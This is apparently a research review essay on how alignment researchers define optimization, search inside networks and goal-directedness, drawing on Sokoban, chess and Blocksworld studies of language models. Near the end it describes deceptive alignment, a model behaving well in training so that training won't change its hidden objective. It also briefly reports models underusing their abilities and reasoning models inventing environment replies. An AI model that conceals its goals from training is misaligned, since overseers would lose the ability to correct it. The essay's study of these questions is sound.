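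Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised several cases in which the number of bits seems wrong. One of them, Toby, compared two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two answers are correct and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. This task is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because many more answers are correct. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only to someone who sees the short program that solves it, and that blind guessing would take longer on it than on the second. His measure therefore depends on what share of the possible answers is correct, not on the skill or effort needed to find one.

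Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI scores about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds an enormous structure around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. This is awkward for a measure that alignment researchers might use, since they would worry about the structure.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan (2018) worried that programmers might unknowingly train a system that does its own optimizing. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, he wanted a definition of optimization that they could check against the code before running it. One common idea is that a system optimizes some quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or its parts were randomly rearranged. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle, because without the cap the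 water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

Filan conceded that the cap may not count against Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of this shape" is the simpler description. He was uneasy about that defence, since a system that optimizes badly but predictably should still count as an optimizer. So he gave a second example, his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do to raise his bank balance. Yet it seems absurd to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

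He later found a case where the comparison fails in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing the board game Go and choosing each move to improve his chances of winning. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the comparison suggests that he is optimizing to lose. One commenter, not fully convinced, replied that if Filan cared only about his side winning, he made a mistake by not handing over to Shin. That would be reasonable if Filan knew Shin was there, but he doesn't, so judging his play requires some account of what he believes.

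Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Evan Hubinger and colleagues took this approach in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which discusses the bottle cap prominently. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Neither a bottle cap nor a liver compares options, so neither is an optimizer. They used the definition to introduce their main subject, mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that run such a search themselves.

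This definition also excludes things that behave exactly like optimizers. A program can play noughts and crosses by examining every continuation of the game before it moves. We could store its move for every possible position in a table and give the table to a second program. Both programs would make the same moves, but only the first would meet the definition.

### Systems that return to a target

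*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) returns to observable behaviour but drops the comparison with a world without the optimizer. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so when builders build a house, the system is the builders, the materials and the site together.

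One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly changes it by a small step that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the later steps bring it back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint writes that this works for any number the computer can store, but it doesn't with the code he prints. If the guess is set to −1, the program settles on −1.414, and if it is set to 100, each step overshoots by more than the last. His definition is at least clear enough for a reader to find the mistake, which is that the program has two target states instead of one and a smaller range of starting states than he thought.

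A ball in a bowl fits the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns there after a push. A thermostat with its heater and room fits too. If someone opens a window for a while, the temperature drops and then returns to 20 degrees. Flint would add that the heating system is easier to retarget than the ball. Turning a dial changes the temperature it returns to, but no tiny change makes the ball settle halfway up the bowl. A tree is also an optimizing system, since it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and often even from a stump. Nobody can point to one part of the tree that optimizes and another that is optimized.

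The bottle cap fails Flint's test because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the set of starting states, and because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint says that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That answer works for livers, but Filan's programmer does need to know whether a particular part optimizes. The training process as a whole obviously does, and the question is whether the network it produces does too.

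Flint's definition avoids a preference ranking, but someone still has to decide which features of a system matter enough to describe. The ball comes to rest because friction turns its motion into heat. If we also track the motion of every molecule in the bowl, the set of possible states doesn't shrink, because the laws of mechanics never bring two different states of an isolated system together into one. The target set is small only if we ignore the molecules. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008 when he wrote that forcing a switch into the right position releases disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, and that the result is an improvement only because we care about the switch and not about the photon.

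Altair's group, Dovetail, has tried to define optimization with even fewer assumptions. *Order-theoretic optimization* uses only an ordering of a system's states and an ordering of moments in time. The system is optimizing if it moves up the ordering of states as time passes, so a ball rolling downhill counts if lower positions rank higher. Dovetail wants to prove general theorems and then apply them to particular AI systems, and a theorem with fewer assumptions holds for more systems.

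The group acknowledges that an ordering alone can't show which of two systems is optimizing more strongly. We would also need something like Yudkowsky's baseline. The choice of ordering is also a problem, because any system that never returns to an earlier state moves up the ordering that ranks its states by when they occur. So the definition is informative only if we fix the ordering before we watch the system.

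### Direct and amortized optimization

The two programs for noughts and crosses illustrate a distinction that Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, brought into AI alignment from statistics. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls a system a direct optimizer if it works out a good answer afresh in each new situation, for instance by searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer uses a learned rule to go straight from a situation to an answer. The computation needed to find good answers during training is spread over all later uses, each of which takes little more. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, used learned guesses to decide which moves to examine in its search.

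Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to behave differently. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends mostly on its objective. An amortized optimizer tends to repeat and extend what worked in training, so its safety also depends on its training data. He thinks human-level AI will probably be mostly amortized, though he is unsure.

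Training an amortized system could also produce a direct optimizer inside it, if search is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge thought this would be hard for most current networks, which have a fixed number of layers and no loops in which to repeat a search. Other researchers have since looked inside trained networks for direct optimizers.

### Looking for search inside networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Unlike the networks Millidge had in mind, it contains loops. The researchers required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates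 them by their consequences and acts on them.

They first trained probes, simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probes predicted fairly accurately which direction the player would next enter from and which direction a box would next leave in. Joined, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and sometimes changed after running into a wall.

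Next, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's numbers to represent the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size achieved at most 34%. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes they could read from the network became more accurate. The network became able to use extra time at about the same stage of training as the routes appeared.

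Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found grids of numbers, which they call path channels, that represent where boxes and the player will go. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 non-path channels. The network's learned weights extend each path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

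Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. The network they studied compares possible plans, which is most of what Hubinger's definition requires, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective. In training, the player received a small penalty for every step, so shorter routes were better. Yet the numbers in the path channels don't depend on a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network acts as if it preferred short routes, but looking inside it would not reveal a stored preference for them.

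Chess provides a test of whether a network without loops can search. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, can choose strong moves even without the engine's usual search program. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies a lot with the position. So a fixed number of layers leaves room for some search, though not necessarily the powerful kind that concerned Millidge.

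Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network doesn't always use the result of this look-ahead. They converted the numbers in each layer into a choice of move, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. The right move was often a sacrifice, and the late layers had shifted towards safer play. When the researchers reduced the weight a late layer gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

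In these puzzles, the network's search finds the winning move, but the network doesn't play it. Calling the network an optimizer because it searches could therefore lead us to predict the wrong move. A measure based on outcomes correctly shows that the network fails the puzzles, but it misses an ability that a small change to the network can bring out. Predicting what the network will do requires information about both its search and its outcomes.

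*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning differently, for language models. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The researchers tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reliably chose "an" where it was right. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features that represented "accountant", and switching off such features made "an" less likely. The models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets, even though the larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time.

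Their definition doesn't require a model to compare plans. A network could have learned to prepare for "accountant" without considering any other word, which Millidge would call amortized optimization. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a search-based definition than the Sokoban studies are, although all of these researchers use the word "planning".

### Checking the six signs

The clearest sign of conceptual progress here is that researchers have distinguished cases that are easy to confuse. The stored table shows that a system can choose well without searching, and Leela's puzzles show that a network can find the right move without playing it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the later output of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model doesn't need to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that is compatible with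 planning from information that changes what a language model writes.

The search-based definition explains intuitions about a few examples, not a long record of arguments like the one Seidel had. It explains why bottle caps and livers are confusing. Designers and natural selection did the searching, but their products go on serving a purpose after the search is over. The definition also explains why judging by results usually works, since useful and improbable arrangements mostly come from a search.

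Flint accepts odd cases like balls and trees as optimizing systems, and Dovetail accepts a ball rolling downhill. Unlike the mathematicians who kept Weierstrass's strange function, they have not yet shown what we would lose by excluding the ball, so accepting it is more like Euler accepting 1/x as a continuous function.

Researchers have not independently agreed on a definition of optimization. A ball in a bowl and the program with the stored table are both optimizing according to Flint, but not according to Hubinger and colleagues. Dovetail agrees with Flint about the ball, but it also uses Flint's phrase "optimizing system", so it probably didn't reach this view independently. In 2012, *How to measure optimisation power* asked whether there was an agreed measure, and one reply dismissed Yudkowsky's as "of little practical use". In 2023, mattmacdermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation*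 was still comparing proposals and asking whether optimization could ever get a standard measure, as information did from Claude Shannon.

The experiments have transferred better than the definitions. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication, in open language models, of the rhyme planning that Anthropic had found in one of its own models. The two Sokoban teams reached similar conclusions by different methods, though they share an author. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the Sokoban network and the research question, but not the original paper or web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings, but they did not discover that the network plans from both ends. This is weak evidence of transfer, because Chung worked on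 both studies and the agents may have encountered the original paper in training. Flint's definition is hard to apply consistently. Flint says in one place that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, and in another gives it as an example of an optimizing system that cycles through its target states.

Few results so far depend on these definitions, but one depends on measuring optimization in bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that a single bit of information can make arbitrarily many bits of optimization possible. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a light that is either red or green. Pressing the button that matches the light sets 1,000 switches exactly as we want, and pressing the other sets them at random. Someone who sees the light can achieve 1,000 bits of optimization every time, while someone who can't see it will fail about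 half the time. We could not state this result using the search-based definition, because it has no unit of measurement.

By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues use the word "mesa-optimizer" in their paper, but none of their experiments depend on it. Their predictions come from knowing what the path channels do. In a later review of his bottle cap post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that both avoids his counterexamples and lets people recognize an optimizer from its mechanism. He also wrote that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation.

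Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimizers comes closest to supporting a testable prediction. Extra time before acting should help little if a network only applies a learned rule, as an amortized optimizer does, but should often improve its choices if it searches, as a direct optimizer does. The Sokoban network solves more levels when it gets extra time before acting. This test helps distinguish the two kinds of optimizer, but it can't settle whether to call a tree or a thermostat an optimizer.

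## Goal-directedness: from interpretation to measurement

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the thermostat to raise a similar problem about goals. We can describe how a thermostat works (when the room is colder than the setting, it switches on the heating), or we can say it has a goal (it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees). Dennett called the first the physical stance and the second the intentional stance. Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought we are entitled to do this whenever it helps us predict what the thing will do.

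*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a thrown stone better than goals do, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

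### Any behaviour maximizes something

Economists and AI researchers usually express a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximizing the average value of some utility function. Some alignment researchers concluded that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because inconsistent choices waste resources.

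In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion doesn't follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behavior is consistent with maximizing some utility function, because the function could rank exactly that history above every other. Suppose a broken robot spins on the spot and sometimes hits a wall. If we assign 1 to precisely those movements and 0 to all others, the robot maximizes utility perfectly, in the same way that random coin flips could be made to look optimized. Saying that a system maximizes utility therefore doesn't rule out any behavior.

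A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between consistent choices and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely, and thinks there is still a pressure towards such behaviour. She also explains why the definition matters. Not all behaviour is dangerous, so a concept that fits all behaviour can't imply that AI is dangerous. Anyone who uses the concept to argue about risk has to say what it excludes.

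### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the utility function it optimizes. The observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. After watching the system, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would produce the observed behaviour, averaged over its possible goals, and D is the probability that a device would produce it, averaged over its possible rules. A goal invented to fit one history adds little to A if simpler goals get more weight.

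In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and a calculation compares two descriptions of it. A device chooses its next move from its last one and whatever is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for a balloon, perhaps with mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than a hundred million times as likely for a device as for an agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the path was about 940 times as likely for an agent. The evidence also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough. After 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but neither description fitted well.

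The answer also depends on the observer's assumptions. On one path, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals would be nearly certain that the triangle is a device, while one who allows such changes would be even more certain that it is an agent.

Another difficulty arises if the observer judges descriptions only by their length. A device's rule can include a general program for working out how to reach a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that program, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also counting the computing time each description needs.

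### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that this test is flawed because it uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so the test could wrongly classify it as an agent. The paper instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent under this definition because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

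Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Trying to go left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches passes the test. A mouse that keeps trying to go right fails, although the two behaved identically before the change.

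A thermostat also fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count a network together with its trial-and-error training as an agent, but usually not the finished network alone, because it no longer changes. They consider this an important insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

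Language models complicate this verdict. Their weights are also usually fixed after training, but we can tell a model that an action now has a different effect, as we would tell a person, and see whether it acts differently.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the degree of goal-directedness as how much better we can predict a system's behavior if we assume it has a certain goal than if we guess at random.

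A system can pursue a goal badly, so they need predictions for every level of competence. For each level, they take the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which means that it has maximum entropy. For a single decision, this makes the probability p of each action proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if β is very large, the system almost always chooses the best one. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses the β that predicts the system best:

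MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

The average is over what the system actually does, the logarithms are natural, and for several decisions we add up the terms.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Getting it has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives this a probability of 80%, which corresponds to β = log 2. The score is

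0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, while one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid Shah's problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so no utility function based on whether it gets the cheese predicts its moves better than chance, and the mouse scores 0. If we allowed utility functions over its moves, a preference for going left would predict them perfectly, and the mouse would score 0.69. Any system that never acts at random would get the maximum score this way. For the same reason, we would learn little by calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

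The researchers tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They calculated the best behaviour for goal regions of different sizes and scored it. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more ways of behaving lead to it. They also searched for the best-fitting utility function, whose score stayed between 32 and 36. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so only those squares appeared to be its goal.

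They also proved that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. A system directed towards next week's state of the world must therefore also be directed towards tomorrow's, so researchers don't have to watch it indefinitely.

### Capability and its use

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor nose, or it may have a perfect nose and not always follow it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to distinguish these cases. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

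(actual performance − baseline) / (full-capability performance − baseline)

The baseline is the performance of random actions, which use none of the model's abilities. If a model scores 65, random actions score 20, and full use of the model's abilities would score 80, its goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75. A weak model can get a 1 by doing as well as it can. A negative number means the model did worse than chance, and a number above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

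They estimated full-capability performance by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a text environment with three, four or five blocks that are each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but a measurement of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about 1 centimetre. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to about a quarter of a centimetre.

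In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added the errors from this test to the true heights in the main task, and simulated a model that builds a tower from the two blocks with the highest resulting estimates. The average height of these towers is the full-capability performance, and towers of two random blocks give the baseline.

The cognitive-effort task gives the model each block's height and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the plan-and-execute task, the model must also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the environment sometimes adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its replies. The combined task leaves out the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

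In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers could not rule out that these two were fully goal-directed.

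Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built its towers anyway. The researchers found that the greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop.

The measure also distinguishes goal-directedness from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores because they built towers as well during the larger task as they did separately. The two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement but did no better than the others when building was part of the larger task, so they got lower scores.

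The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks collapses before it is finished and the model can either give up or start again. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed below its full capability.

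A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead of the one in the prompt. The results also come from models that are now well behind the best. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

### What a capable agent must know

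Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from success at many goals and ask what it implies. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. We can give the agent any goal made up of at most n steps, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that we can then work out the probability P of any of these transitions from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

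√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of up to 5,001 steps.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time, and we want to recover this number. The robot has to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so as k increases, it switches from right to left at about k = 70. We can therefore recover the probability from its choices, even if nothing inside the robot looks like the number 0.7.

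Agents that only pursue goals one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

This result is not trivial in the way Shah described. Older theorems let us fit a utility function and beliefs even to a system that acts at random and may have learned nothing. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds at goals we give it, which a random system would not. But they show only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and here it means just a table of transition probabilities.

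*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It also covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples vary the case of a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, we can't tell whether the mouse is looking for it or wandering about. If we replace the mouse with a stone, the stone can't move, so staying still is the best it can do. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, all the mouse's choices are equally good.

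MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives 0 in all three cases, because every available behaviour has the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard object that without cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This objection is weak because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a world without cheese gives no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

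Their point about how finely we describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. For any goal with n conditions, there is a narrower one with n + 1, and the same behaviour may fit both. The same problem arose in MacDermott and colleagues' experiment, where the system seemed to aim only for the nearest goal squares.

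Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The causal models behind MEG don't allow this circular dependence. Game theory can handle some cases of it, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

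Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They admit that the classifiers may be at fault. The Sokoban researchers did find plans inside a network, but they looked at its activity during play instead of its weights.

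Researchers can answer much of this criticism by stating which goal a score is relative to. A passenger on a train may be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both speeds are objective. Similarly, the mouse scores 0.19 for getting the cheese, given a particular list of actions and outcomes, and anyone who uses that list will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as tools if people make such assumptions clear.

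But this works only if someone already suspects the right goal. Alignment researchers care most about the goals nobody thought to test for, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be misleadingly low when a system pursues one.

### Errors that fit no goal

One way to avoid naming a goal is to ask only how consistent a system's mistakes are. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the standard formula

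error = bias² + variance

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 3 kilograms too high. Its mean squared error is 9, all from bias. A second scale reads 3 kilograms too high half the time and 3 kilograms too low the other half. Its mean squared error is also 9, but all from variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

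According to the paper, an AI system's errors from bias look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, while errors from variance look more like industrial accidents. The paper argues that when AI systems act undesirably, it is often because they are a "hot mess" whose behaviour fits no goal. The phrase comes from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, whereas Grace expects roughly the opposite.

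Consistency isn't the same as goal-directedness, though. The first scale is perfectly consistent but has no goal. And a system with a single hidden goal could make very different mistakes in different situations, if each calls for different means.

### Do the measures agree?

We can apply two of the measures to the same mice. As before, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and its utility is 1 or −1. For MEG, we record only where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes.

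| Mouse | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, but could always find it | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, and can't do any better | 0.19 | 1 |
| Always goes left, but could always find the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese, but could always find it | 0.69 | −1 |

The two measures use different scales and also rank agents differently. Under MEG, a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as goal-directed as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. Under Everitt and colleagues' measure, the mouse that avoids the cheese ranks last.

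The other definitions conflict when applied to real systems. Orseau and colleagues think AlphaGo's network strongly invites the intentional stance, while Kenton and colleagues usually don't count a network as an agent once its training is over. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in only one of two diagrams of the mouse, although both describe essentially the same situation.

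These disagreements are striking because the research groups overlap. Tom Everitt co-authored every measure discussed here except Orseau and colleagues' and the one based on error-incoherence. In the wider field, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that "agent" still has no standard definition, and treats goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions of being an agent.

The measures may disagree because "goal-directed" covers several properties, as "continuous" once did. These include being predictable from a goal, adapting when the effects of one's actions change, and using all of one's abilities on a task. The rock, the mice and the GPT-4 models show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. Separating them is the clearest conceptual progress so far. If researchers gave each property its own name, the measures would no longer have to agree,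 just as nobody expects every continuous function to be uniformly continuous.

Researchers can also draw some inferences from the concept. Richens and colleagues' proof requires an agent that can achieve goals several steps ahead, as their exception for one-step agents shows. But the proof doesn't use any of the measures of goal-directedness. It assumes only that the agent is good at achieving goals we give it, not that it has goals of its own.

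Shah's argument and MEG together explain why utility maximization failed as a test of goal-directedness. People could describe anything as maximizing utility because they let the utility function depend on the system's own actions. The new definitions have much less past success to explain, apart from the everyday usefulness of the intentional stance.

MacDermott and colleagues accept the odd case of the cheese-avoiding mouse mainly for simplicity, and note that they could give it a negative score by changing a sign. That change would sacrifice very little, whereas mathematicians who excluded Weierstrass's function would have had to restrict theorems that are true of it.

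Other researchers have found the theorem easier to build on than the measures. Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail and was not involved in the original proof, was able to use its definitions to prove further results. Everitt and colleagues have published their test environment, but they think establishing their measure would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Their own study used four main tasks in one domain.

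## Learned goals: from inner optimizers to tests for reward-seeking

Everitt and colleagues gave their models a goal in the prompt and measured how fully the models pursued it. Alignment researchers also want to know what goals a model learns in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the grader, but that choice doesn't determine which goals the model learns. Researchers have changed their vocabulary for this problem several times since 2019, and only some of the changes let them answer a question they couldn't answer before.

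### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced mesa-optimizers in 2019, they distinguished two objectives. The base objective is what training rewards, and the mesa-objective is what the trained model itself searches for. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the developers want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

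The robot that pushes dirt under a rug, because its developers reward it for leaving no visible dirt, is an example of outer failure. For an inner failure, suppose the developers correctly reward a robot for cleaning, but clean floors always shone in training, so the robot learns to make floors shine. It might then pour polish on a carpet. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective.

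The distinction was useful because a better reward helps the first robot but not necessarily the second. But it assumes that a trained model contains an objective we could compare with the base objective. Critics objected that a trained model may not be trying to maximize anything, or may have picked up many habits that no single objective sums up. The Sokoban network partly supports them, because it usually takes the shorter route although nobody has found a preference for short routes stored in it. For most models, no one could say how to check a claim about the mesa-objective, and the new term did not help with that.

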